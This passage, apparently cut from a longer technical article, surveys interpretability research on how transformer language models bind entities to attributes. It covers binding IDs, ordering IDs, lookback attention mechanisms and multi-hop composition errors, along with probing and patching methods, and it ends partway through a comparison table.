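# Binding errors and multi-hop composition errors in transformers: mechanisms and detection

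## Facts in the prompt, facts in the weights, and three kinds of error

Large language models answer factual questions using the text of the prompt and the parameters, or weights, learned in training. They can fail with either source even when they have all the information they need. In a binding error, a model gives one person's attribute to another. For example, if the prompt includes the facts that Alice lives in France and Bob lives in Thailand, the model may answer that Bob lives in France. In a composition error, a model can correctly name the performer of *Imagine* (John Lennon) and John Lennon's spouse (Yoko Ono), but gives the wrong name for the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*. In a third, related error, a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to recall A when given B.

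Most research on these errors is in interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies the computations inside a trained network as well as its answers. Following this research requires a rough understanding of how such a network works.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically 32 in a model with seven billion parameters. The vector at one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state. After the last layer, an output map turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model emits one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

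Each layer changes a hidden state by adding two things to it:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a$ comes from attention, and $m$ comes from the feed-forward part of the layer. Because each layer only adds to the hidden state, researchers also call this running sum the residual stream.

For each position, attention computes a set of weights over positions and adds a weighted mix of their contents. Only attention moves information between positions, and a mask blocks all later positions, so information flows only forward. In "Alice lives in France", the hidden states at "Alice" cannot depend on "France". A model can link the two only at "France" or later.

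The feed-forward part works on each position separately. One matrix detects patterns in the hidden state, and a second adds information associated with those patterns. Much stored knowledge seems to enter here. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, disabled parts of two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, as they processed about 1,200 statements, such as "Beats Music is owned by", that the models normally completed correctly. The early feed-forward layers were the main source of the detailed information about the subject that builds up at the subject's last token. In the upper layers, close to half of the 50 words most strongly represented at that token related to the subject. Attention then carried the relevant attribute to the last position in the statement. Blocking attention from that position to the subject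 in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent.

The division of labour between attention and feed-forward layers is not strict. Geva and colleagues found that attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) often encode links between subjects and attributes in their own weights. Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models (at most 87 million parameters) with no feed-forward layers. When they used the freed parameters for more attention layers, overall prediction was almost as good as in a standard transformer of equal size. The attention-only models did better on a science test that supplies a passage containing the answer, scoring 0.742 against 0.661. They did worse on a word-prediction test that relied on recall, but better on it when both kinds of model were trained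 on ordinary web text. So feed-forward layers tend to store facts, but attention can take over part of that job. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) proposes a similar account, in which attention heads convey which sequence the model is processing and feed-forward layers hold the memory of it.

### In-context facts and stored facts

The Alice and Bob example comes from *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023). The prompt states that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, then asks which city Bob lives in. Alice and Bob are entities, the countries are their attributes, and a binding is the model's internal link between an entity and its attribute. These are in-context facts. The model can't have learned where this Bob lives from its training text, so it has to form the binding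 in its hidden states while it processes the prompt. Feng and Steinhardt found that models do this with an abstract tag, the binding ID, which an entity and its attribute share.

Stored facts are those that training has put into the weights, such as who performed *Imagine*. Models often need both stored and in-context facts. To answer "Bangkok", a model needs the in-context fact that Bob belongs with Thailand and the stored fact that Bangkok is Thailand's capital. To study binding alone, experimenters therefore remove anything the model could recall from its weights. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) pair eight nouns with eight action words at random and draw new pairs for every trial, so a noun alone gives no clue to its partner.

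The standard example for stored facts is the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) uses throughout. Completing it takes two hops, or steps of retrieval: from *Imagine* to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, which the prompt never mentions. A model that completes the sentence immediately has to work out the bridge entity in its hidden states, which is called latent reasoning. With chain of thought, the model first writes "The performer of Imagine is John Lennon", which puts the bridge entity in the text, where attention can use it.

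The problem of matching attributes to their owners predates language models. In experiments by the psychologist Anne Treisman, people who saw coloured shapes for a fifth of a second sometimes reported the colour of one with the shape of another, which suggested that vision registers features separately and must then join them. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that the neural networks of their day lacked the structured representations needed to distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John". Paul Smolensky responded with a scheme that binds a role to its filler by taking the tensor product of their vectors.

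### The three errors defined

Suppose a prompt contains entities $e_1, \dots, e_n$ with attributes $a_1, \dots, a_n$, and the question is about $e_t$. A wrong answer is a misbinding if it equals $a_j$ for some other entity in the prompt, $j \neq t$. For example, answering "Paris" for Bob is a misbinding because France is Alice's country. Answering "Oslo" is an invention, since it has no basis in the prompt.

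*InstaBind-Lite* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to models that answer questions about pictures, using 524 photographs with groups of three to six similar objects. Six of the seven models tested gave another object's attribute or position more often than one that fitted no object in the group. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, made the first error on 34 percent of all questions and the second on 8 percent. Gemini-3.5-Flash was the exception, with 6 and 10 percent.

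Because misbinding is defined only by the output, a model that picks at random from the attributes in the prompt also produces misbindings, half the time with two entities and seven times in eight with eight. Xu and colleagues argue against random picking because between 77 and 85 percent of the misplaced answers came from an adjacent object. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since most of their groups have three objects, and a random choice between the two wrong ones lands on a neighbour two times in three.

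Identifying a composition error takes three observations of the same model: it answers the first hop correctly, answers the second hop correctly, and gets the two-hop question wrong when it doesn't write out intermediate steps. Biran and colleagues selected their failures this way from 82,020 two-hop queries. They also had to exclude correct answers that the model reached without combining the two facts. For example, a model can complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" because her name often occurs near the song's title, without identifying Lennon as the performer. So they dropped every query for which the model gave the right answer to a truncated version, either "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". Such shortcuts are common. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, cites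 work in which performance fell by nearly a factor of three once the shortcuts were removed. The two-hop curse is a special case of composition error in which the model learned the two facts in separate documents.

A reversal failure, or the reversal curse, occurs when a model learns a fact from training text that presents it in only one order and cannot recall it in the other. Suppose every relevant training sentence had the form "John Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono". A model with this failure completes that sentence correctly but fails to answer "Whose spouse is Yoko Ono?" The example is artificial because real training text about such a famous couple contains both orders, so a clean test requires control over the training data. The term applies only to facts stored in the weights. The question "Who lives in Thailand?", asked about the prompt with Alice and Bob, also goes from attribute to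 entity, but the wrong answer "Alice" is a misbinding because the fact is in the prompt.

### One wrong answer, several causes

When a model answers wrongly, it may lack the fact, or it may have the fact and misapply it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a behavioural test to tell these apart, which rephrases the question several times without adding hints. If any version brings out the correct answer, the knowledge was accessible and the model misapplied it. If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, the paper calls the error a confabulation and takes the knowledge to be absent or out of reach. It counts an admission of uncertainty as neither. The labels stabilise after about ten paraphrases, but the share of confabulations is only an upper bound on what a model lacks, since one more paraphrase might have brought out the correct answer.

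This test would mislead if applied to a two-hop question as a whole. If a model fails every paraphrase of the *Imagine* question, the test would classify the error as a confabulation even if the model can state both facts on request. One has to test each hop separately, as the definition of a composition error requires.

A model that answers "Paris" when asked where Bob lives may have gone wrong in several ways. It may never have linked Bob to Thailand. It may have formed the link correctly but produced an output that did not depend on it, which Ravulapalli and colleagues call a legible failure because the right binding can still be read from the hidden state. It may have got as far as Thailand but lacked the name of the capital, with Paris as a likely guess. Or it may have ignored the prompt and answered "Paris" because that is a common answer to questions about cities. Behavioural tests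 can settle some of this. Asking for the capital of Thailand checks the stored fact, and changing France to Japan in the prompt shows whether the answer changes to "Tokyo" or stays "Paris". But no question put to the model can distinguish a missing link from one that is present but unused. The distinction matters because a missing link requires someone to supply the information again, while a correction inside the model might be enough for an unused one.

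The *Imagine* question has the same ambiguity. A model that replies "John Lennon" may not know whom Lennon married, or it may have retrieved both names. Pan and colleagues describe failures in which the bridge entity outweighs the final answer in the output, and others in which the model finds the bridge entity too late for the remaining layers to use it.

Confident falsehoods about single facts also arise in different ways inside the model. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), some come from the same recall process as true answers, which starts from what the model associates with the subject, while others arise independently of the subject. The first kind is much harder to distinguish from correct answers using the model's hidden states.

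### Reading hidden states and changing them

A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, trained to read one piece of information from a model's hidden states. To test for Bob's country, researchers collect hidden states from many prompts of the same form, train the probe to predict the correct country, and measure its accuracy on prompts not used in training. High accuracy shows that a simple classifier can extract the information, but not that the model uses it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes the probe as "an external decoder, not the model's own readout".

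Probes can also score well for the wrong reasons, so controls matter as much as accuracy. Ravulapalli and colleagues keep the list of pairs fixed and change only which entity the question names. A probe that had learned only which attributes occur in the prompt, or which came last, would give the same answer for every entity and score at chance. Another control is to train the same probe on randomized labels. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examines wrong answers about stored facts, and its trained probe marked the correct answer as still readable in 27 to 31 percent of failures, depending on the model. With randomized labels the figure was 10 to 15 percent, so a good part of the 27 to 31 percent would have appeared even without meaningful labels.

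Patching tests whether a hidden state affects the model's answer. Feng and Steinhardt run the model on the prompt about Alice and Bob, then on a second prompt with other names and countries. They replace the hidden states at "France" in the first prompt with those at a country in the second, leave everything else unchanged, and ask where Alice lives. If the answer switches to the new country's capital, the states at that position help to determine it; if nothing changes, they play no part. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, rates the causal evidence from patching as strong and that from probing as weak. However, each replacement needs a separate run of the model, and the intervention can introduce artifacts. A change in the answer also doesn't show which part of the copied state caused it.

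Two further methods turn a hidden state into words. The logit lens applies the model's output map to a state from a middle layer, as if that layer were the last:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h)$$

where $h$ is the hidden state and $W_U$ the output map. The result is a ranking of words and requires no training. It does assume that middle layers represent things in the same coordinates as the final one, and in early layers the output is often unintelligible.

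Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) insert the hidden state into a different prompt instead. Biran and colleagues use a prompt that gives short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ends with a placeholder, "x". They replace the hidden state of "x" with the one recorded at "Imagine" and let the model continue. If it goes on to describe John Lennon, they conclude that the state at "Imagine" already encoded him. The logit lens is the special case in which the state goes straight into the final layer.

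This conclusion needs care because the layers after the insertion can add their own knowledge. A state that encodes only John Lennon might yield "Yoko Ono" because later layers supply his wife's name. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested how far this goes with six kinds of factual question. A Llama 3.1 model given only the original text and the question, without hidden states, averaged 0.64, while Patchscopes on the same model averaged 0.38. In a further experiment, the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge rather than that of the model under study. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that even a faithful description mentioning Paris is evidence only that the hidden state encodes Paris, not that the model endorses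 Paris as its answer.

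## Binding IDs: the tags that link an entity to its attribute

Information in a transformer flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at "Alice" cannot contain the country that follows. It can still contain an address that a later state associates with the country, as *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (2026) points out. Feng and Steinhardt proposed such an address, the binding ID, in 2023.

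### The hypothesis

If the pairs in the prompt are numbered from 0, Alice and France are pair 0 and Bob and Thailand are pair 1. According to the hypothesis, the model forms a tag for each pair, the binding ID $k$, which does not depend on the names or countries involved. It stores the name with tag 0 at "Alice" and the country with tag 0 at "France". When a question is about Alice, the model retrieves the attribute with tag 0.

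Feng and Steinhardt further proposed that the model combines content and tag by simple addition:

$$\text{entity state} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \text{attribute state} = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here $f_E(e)$ represents the entity, $f_A(a)$ represents the attribute, and $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ are the vectors for tag $k$. Alice and France share the number $k$, but the vector that encodes it on an entity can differ from the one that encodes it on an attribute.

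The hypothesis also requires that nothing else in these states affects the answer. Two predictions follow, which Feng and Steinhardt call factorizability and position independence.

### Testing the two predictions

Factorizability means that swapping the content of a state leaves the binding intact. Suppose a second prompt begins "Carol lives in the capital city of Italy". The state at "Italy" should contain only Italy and tag 0. If it replaces the state at "France" in the first prompt, the model should place Alice in Rome. If the model instead bound pairs by writing the person's name into the state at the country, the imported state would link Italy to Carol and leave Alice without a country.

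Feng and Steinhardt ran this test by patching the states at every layer of LLaMA-30b, an open model from 2023. Importing a country changed the answer only for the person in that pair. When they imported a name, the model matched the new name with the old country. When they imported both, the model matched the new name with the new country, and when asked about the old name, it showed no clear preference among the candidates.

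Position independence means that the model links an entity to its attribute by matching their tags, not by how close the words are. The models in these experiments use rotary position embeddings, which supply position information inside each attention layer instead of adding it to the hidden state. Experimenters can therefore change the position that attention uses for a state without changing the state itself. Feng and Steinhardt gradually shifted the positions of the two names until they had swapped, then did the same with the two countries. If the binding had depended on position, the answers would have reversed. Swapping the names changed almost nothing. Moving a country later in the prompt made it somewhat more likely as an answer, whichever person the question named. They treat this small effect as a general bias towards later attributes and correct for it when they measure accuracy.

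They also argue, informally, that any mechanism with both properties amounts to a binding ID mechanism. That argument leaves open what the tag encodes.

### Swapping the tags

A more direct test changes the tags and leaves the names and countries alone. It needs the tag vectors, but experimenters can't observe these separately from the content. They can estimate the difference between two tags, because the content averages out over many prompts:

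$$\Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0) \approx \text{mean state at second attribute} - \text{mean state at first attribute}$$

Feng and Steinhardt estimated $\Delta_A$, and the corresponding $\Delta_E$ for entities, from 500 samples. Adding $\Delta_A$ to the state at "France" turns its tag from 0 to 1, and subtracting $\Delta_A$ from the state at "Thailand" turns its tag from 1 to 0:

$$f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(0) + \Delta_A = f_A(\text{France}) + b_A(1)$$

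$$f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(1) - \Delta_A = f_A(\text{Thailand}) + b_A(0)$$

Alice still has tag 0, which now belongs to Thailand, so the model should answer "Bangkok" when asked where she lives. Swapping the tags on the names instead should have the same effect. With both swaps, Alice and France both have tag 1, so the answer should return to "Paris".

| Change to LLaMA-30b's hidden states | Accuracy, first person | Accuracy, second person |
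|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap tags on the attributes | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap tags on the entities | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

The near-zero accuracies mean that the model consistently gave the other person's city. Accuracy here compares only the two answers that the prompt supports, so a model that was guessing would score about 0.5. The experimenters had deliberately caused misbinding in a model that otherwise almost never made this error.

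The altered bindings also affect answers that require a further reasoning step. One variant adds statements that the person living in Paris likes tan, the person living in Edinburgh likes rust, and so on, and the model must say which colour a named person likes. LLaMA-65b answered 73 to 79 percent of these questions correctly. Swapping one side's tags reduced this to 24 to 28 percent, and swapping both sides' tags restored it to 71 to 77 percent. The method also works when each statement joins three terms, such as a name, a country and a hobby.

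### When tags lie close together

Tags are vectors, so some are nearer to each other than others. To test whether this distance matters, Feng and Steinhardt gave both pairs in a prompt the same tag, which reduced LLaMA-13b to guessing. They then gave each pair a new tag by adding vectors built from combinations of the tag differences they had measured in prompts with three people. Accuracy recovered when the two new tags were far apart, even for combinations well outside the range of the original tags, but stayed near 50 percent when they were close together.

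Misbinding can occur when two pairs have nearly the same tag. The model still has both countries available, but the tags don't show which one belongs to Alice.

Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, provides a simple model of this kind of confusion. Zhou studied the hidden state at the end of the question and found that it moves to one of a series of locations, or addresses, one for each fact in the prompt. Suppose that the state equals the correct address plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction, and that the model reads out the fact whose address is nearest. With two addresses at distance $d$, the probability of an error is

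$$P(\text{error}) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{d}{2\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. At $d = 0$ the probability is one half, as in Feng and Steinhardt's experiment. It falls to 16 percent at $d = 2\sigma$ and to about 2 percent at $d = 4\sigma$.

Addresses crowd together in longer lists. In prompts with eight facts, the distance between the last two addresses was 44 percent of the distance between the first two in Qwen2.5-7B, 25 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and 13 percent in Gemma-3-4B. Zhou tried to redirect questions to particular facts by adding a vector to the hidden state, and this worked better the farther a fact's address was from its nearest neighbour. But this measures how easily an intervention reaches a fact, not how often the model makes errors without one. When Zhou inserted the model's own state for the intended question, the redirection usually succeeded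 at every list length. The experiments therefore establish that crowded addresses can cause misbinding, but not how much ordinary misbinding they explain.

Feng and Steinhardt suggested that certain attention heads compare the tags, since an attention score is a product of two vectors, a query from the attending position and a key from the position it attends to. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They compared queries and keys that match on a chosen feature with ones that don't, and used the difference to find the few dimensions in which the match takes place. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, they found such low-dimensional subspaces for features involved in binding.

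### How general the tags are

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they examined from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and their interventions became more effective as models grew. The tags also transferred between tasks. Working with prompts about three people and their capitals, they erased the tags, which reduced accuracy to chance (33 percent), and inserted tags measured on a different task:

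- Tags from the capitals task itself restored accuracy to 88 percent.
- Tags from prompts of the form "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" gave 87 percent.
- Tags from prompts about people's favourite foods gave 80 percent, and tags from prompts about coloured shapes gave 71 percent.
- Tags from short biographies gave only 47 percent. In this task the attribute is a whole sentence, so no single token holds it.

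Random vectors left accuracy at 31 percent. The high figures for foods and shapes suggest that the model uses mostly the same tags across subjects.

Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception they call direct binding. They gave a fine-tuned 13-billion-parameter model a multiple-choice task that listed the options first, for example "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. They then copied in hidden states from a prompt with the two letters exchanged. Copying only the states at the last token of "Negative" or "Positive" and the space after it switched the model's answers almost completely, even though the text at those positions was identical in both prompts. If the model had used binding IDs, the copied states would have contained the same option and tag as before, and the answers would not have changed. The model must therefore have stored the letter itself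 in the state at the option. Tests for binding IDs would miss a binding stored this way.

Networks without a transformer's architecture can also develop tags. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct continuation is "tall". They swapped the tag vectors at the final word and counted how often the answer switched to the other attribute. The answer switched in 100 percent of cases, both in a transformer and in a plain feed-forward network with no attention.

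The training data mattered more. With a vocabulary of only five words, the answer switched in 23 percent of cases. When every word in training served only as an entity or only as an attribute, the rate was 44 percent. A network trained on data with little variety can apparently solve much of the task by learning facts about individual words, which makes an abstract tag less necessary.

### A tag or a record of order?

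In all the prompts so far, the binding ID matches the order of mention, so Alice and France, which come first, have tag 0. The "respectively" prompts do not separate the ID from the order, because there the order defines the pairs. The test of position independence does not separate them either, because it changes where attention finds a state but not what the state contains, which may include a record of the order.

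Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, looked directly for order in the model's hidden states. Their prompts place seven objects in seven boxes, starting with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ask what one of the boxes contains. They collected hidden states at the box's name in the question and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, one direction followed the order of the boxes. Moving the state for Box Z one step along this direction changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", and two steps changed it to "map". Larger steps sometimes repeated or skipped an object. Dai and colleagues call the value along this direction the ordering ID.

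Dai and colleagues checked that the direction encodes order rather than distance in tokens. Adding filler such as "I will find out that" at the start of the prompt moved every box to a later token but barely changed its position along the direction. They then removed the relation between object and box, using sentences such as "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The positions of objects and boxes along the direction remained strongly correlated, only slightly less than before. They conclude that the direction mainly encodes order and carries little information about whether a relation exists.

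With one person per statement, the order of names and the order of facts coincide. Zhou separated them with prompts such as "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. In each of the three models, the hidden state after a question about Carol was closer to the typical state for a second fact than to that for a third in more than 96 percent of such cases. Zhou also measured the average change in hidden state between questions about two facts and added it to questions in new prompts. In Qwen, a vector chosen by the order of facts redirected the answer as intended in 65 percent of cases, and one chosen by the order of names never did. In Llama, the vector chosen by the order of facts worked in only 12 percent of cases. With filler text between the facts, the answers again followed order far more often than distance.

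Li and Webb tested whether attention heads convey a pair's position or the identity of its words. "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" and "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice" contain the same pairs and have the same answer, "friendly", but Alice's pair comes first in one and second in the other. Li and Webb copied the output of individual attention heads at the final word from the first sequence into the second. Two heads in the first layer pushed the answer from "friendly" towards "tall", the attribute that comes first in the second sequence, so these heads conveyed the pair's position rather than the name "Alice".

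Most of this evidence concerns the state after the question or at its final word. Together with the experiments on Alice and Bob, it suggests that order and tag are two aspects of the same thing. Order of mention sets the tag's value, and that value works as a tag because the model links entities and attributes whose values match. Two of Feng and Steinhardt's results support the claim about matching. After the double swap, Alice and France both have the value that normally belongs to the second pair, and the model still connects them. Combinations of tag vectors that correspond to no place in the list also work if they are far enough apart. In Zhou's example with two subjects, the count advances with each fact, so Alice and Bob, who share an attribute, also share an address.

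Words with no stated relation can also have matching order values, so a probe that reads bindings from hidden states by order alone could link the apple to Box E even when nothing in the text places it there.

### Adding the relation

When a text states several things about each person, the model needs more than a single number per pair. If Alice was born in Austin and lives in Paris, while Bob was born in Perm and lives in Berlin, the model has to find the right attribute by both person and relation. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) found in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* that models index both, a scheme they call a Cell-based Binding Representation. It resembles a table with a row for each entity and a column for each relation, so Paris is in cell (1, 2) and Berlin is in cell (2, 2).

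To find the table, the researchers took hidden states at the attributes in layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct and fitted a regression to predict the row and column numbers. Two to five directions were enough for a close fit. The attributes formed a rough grid when plotted along the two most important directions. Results were similar for Qwen3-8B.

They then tested whether the model uses the grid. They moved the state at an attribute such as "Berlin" to many points on the plane and recorded the model's score for "Berlin" as the answer to its question. The score was highest within Berlin's cell and declined smoothly outside it. Disturbing the states along the grid's directions reduced accuracy sharply, while disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

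Order of mention does not explain all of the results. In one test, Dai and colleagues kept the description of the first entity fixed and shuffled the attributes of the second and third. A regression fitted to the shuffled texts still predicted row and column numbers in the original texts well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.8. The column number therefore depends largely on an attribute's relation, as the text first introduced it, rather than on the attribute's own position. Relations with similar meanings, such as "works as" and "serves as", also had similar positions in the grid, which counting alone would not produce. If closeness causes confusion here as it does between binding IDs, models should mix up attributes of similar relations more often than those of dissimilar ones.

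The grid's position varies with context. Directions fitted to texts on one subject predicted the indices less reliably for texts on another, but the predictions improved after the researchers shifted the states by the average difference between the two subjects. Within a known setting, the method can identify bindings accurately. In texts that describe a nurse and a CEO and give the gender of each, it identified the correct owner of an attribute in 95 percent of cases when the pairing followed the occupational stereotype and in 94 percent when it went against it. These texts were artificial, and the study does not explain how the model computes the indices.

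### Additive addresses and what sparse autoencoders miss

*Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) studies how a model could construct such an address, using a transformer small enough to analyse completely. The transformer has two layers and no feed-forward parts, and it learned to answer questions about lists of facts without error. *Investigating Relational Composition*, which appears to describe the same project, explains that each prompt contains five to eight facts, each made up of an entity, a relation, a value and a comma. The prompt then asks for the value that goes with one entity and relation.

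In the first layer, the model writes two things at the comma after each fact. One attention head writes the value, or payload. The other writes an address:

$$\text{address}(e, r) \approx \mu + u_e + v_r$$

where $\mu$ is a constant vector, $u_e$ depends only on the entity and $v_r$ only on the relation. This sum accounts for 99.8 percent of the variation between the addresses of different pairs. In the second layer, attention compares the question with every address and copies the payload from the best match. It selected the correct fact in all 8,000 test prompts. When the experimenters copied the target's address onto another fact, the model wavered between the two. When they also corrupted the original address, it switched firmly to the other fact.

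Unlike a binding ID, this address records which entity and relation the fact concerns, and it doesn't depend on order. So a transformer can bind without order-based tags, although evidence suggests that language models do use them. Both kinds of address pose a problem for sparse autoencoders, a popular interpretability tool. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild hidden states from a large set of learned directions, using only a few at a time. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, will correspond to one recognisable concept.

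The project trained sparse autoencoders on the small model and measured how well the best single feature identified each payload and each address, using the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. After the first layer, payloads scored 0.958 and addresses 0.195. A linear probe read the addresses from the same hidden states with 100 percent accuracy, and the autoencoder rebuilt those states almost perfectly, but it spread each address over several features. It did somewhat better on the output of the address head alone, where the best features scored 0.585 for entities and 0.778 for relations. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) had warned in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* that binding by ID vectors could become "dark matter", information that a model represents but a search for meaningful features misses.

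The difficulty may lie partly in how researchers read the features. *Order by Scale* (2025) describes another small transformer, which encodes the order of two items by giving them different weights in a sum. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026) finds features in this model whose strength varies with the order, so a researcher who checked only whether the features were active would miss the order. In a language model, a search for a single feature meaning "Bob lives in Thailand" could fail in the same way even when the binding is intact. A probe trained on the pairing could still find the binding.

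## How the model looks up a bound attribute, and how it picks the wrong one

Shared tags keep Bob linked to Thailand as the model processes the rest of the text. To answer a question, the model still has to find the right attribute and move it to the last position, where it produces the answer. This lookup depends on matching an attention query at one position to a key at another, and if the query matches the wrong key, the model retrieves someone else's attribute.

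### Lookbacks

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced a complete lookup in Llama-3-70B. The prompts are short stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model's task is to output what Carla believes the cup contains.

Researchers have found a pattern they call a lookback, in which the model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token alongside the payload, which is the information the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs the payload. An attention head turns the pointer into a query and the address into a key. Because the query and key come from the same source, they match strongly, and the head copies the payload to the later token.

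Answering the question about Carla takes two consecutive lookbacks, both of which use ordering IDs, the values that record order of mention. In the binding lookback, the address at "coffee" consists of the ordering IDs of Carla and the cup, and the payload is the ordering ID of the drink. The last token holds a pointer with the same two IDs, and matching it to the address returns something like "drink number two". The answer lookback then uses "drink number two" as its pointer and returns the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this method because they process a story before the question appears, and storing addresses beside useful information prepares for many possible questions.

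The evidence for two separate steps comes from patching the hidden state at the last token, a colon. Suppose a second story introduces Carla before Bob and has her fill her cup with tea. Copying the state at its colon into the run on the original story after layer 56 made the model answer "tea", so the state already contained the word by then. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories but is what a pointer to the first drink retrieves from the original. Similar patches located the ordering IDs at the names and objects in layers 20 to 34 and at the drinks in layers 33 to 38. The experiments used 80 stories that the model answered correctly, so the results describe successful lookups with two candidates.

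*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) provides further evidence that models re-read a binding when they need it. Its prompts gave colours to two entities, and the researchers tried to decode the colours from the hidden state at one entity. That entity's own colours were only slightly easier to decode than the other's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model. The advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. A probe of the hidden state at a name that appears long after the relevant facts may therefore find little, even when the model can still answer.

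If a text gives several facts about each person, the pointer needs two coordinates, one for the entity and one for the relation. Dai and colleagues, who found the grid of entities and relations, used questions such as "given like Sean to Perm, Jose to?" The example pair indicates the relation, here current residence, and "Jose" indicates the entity. When they shifted the state at "Perm" by one column of the grid, the score of the original answer fell and the score of Jose's attribute in the next column rose. Shifting the state at "Jose" by one row also lowered the score of the original answer, but raised the score of the next person's residence.

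Copying the word correctly at the end can also depend on whether other tokens in the prompt attend to it. He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, gave Qwen3-8B prompts that state a friend's name, such as Einstein, and then ask for it. Two groups of layers did nearly all the copying, one around layer 20 of 36 and one near the end. When the researchers stopped the other tokens in the prompt from attending to the name, the model often produced a different form of it, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt templates, it often gave a wrong answer, such as "Mouse" for "Nobel". In those templates, the last token also attended less to the name. When the researchers restored that attention, the model named the right person in almost every case.

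### Positional, lexical and reflexive pointers

With two characters, a pointer that records order is enough. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested whether it is still enough in lists of up to 20 groups of entities, and found that models combine three mechanisms, each with its own kind of pointer. An example is a prompt in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, followed by the question "What does Tim love?"

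- The positional mechanism stores the place of Tim's group in the list, 4, and retrieves the item in group 4.
- The lexical mechanism stores the entity in the question, Tim, and retrieves the item that belongs to Tim.
- The reflexive mechanism stores a pointer to the answer, tea, and retrieves that word from the prompt.

The reflexive mechanism looks circular, because the model seems to need the answer in order to find it. The reason for the mechanism is that tokens cannot attend to later tokens. To answer "Who loves tea?" with the lexical mechanism, the query would have to match a record of tea in the state at "Tim", but that state cannot contain one because "tea" comes later.

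To solve this, the model can use attention to copy a pointer to Tim into the state at "tea" when it processes the list. When "tea" appears again in the question, attention retrieves the pointer from the earlier "tea". The pointer then moves to the last token, where the model uses it to find "Tim" and copy the name.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route by blocking attention in Gemma-2-2B on a task about objects in boxes, where the model's accuracy is normally 98 percent. When the answer came before the queried word in its group, blocking attention from that word in the question to its earlier occurrence and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6 percent. When the answer came after the queried word, the model could use the lexical mechanism, and accuracy was still 90 percent even with attention blocked from the word in the question to every entity in the list.

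### One patch, three answers

In an ordinary prompt all three mechanisms lead to the same answer, so the output can't show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues separated them with pairs of prompts like this one:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? |
| Second prompt | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? |

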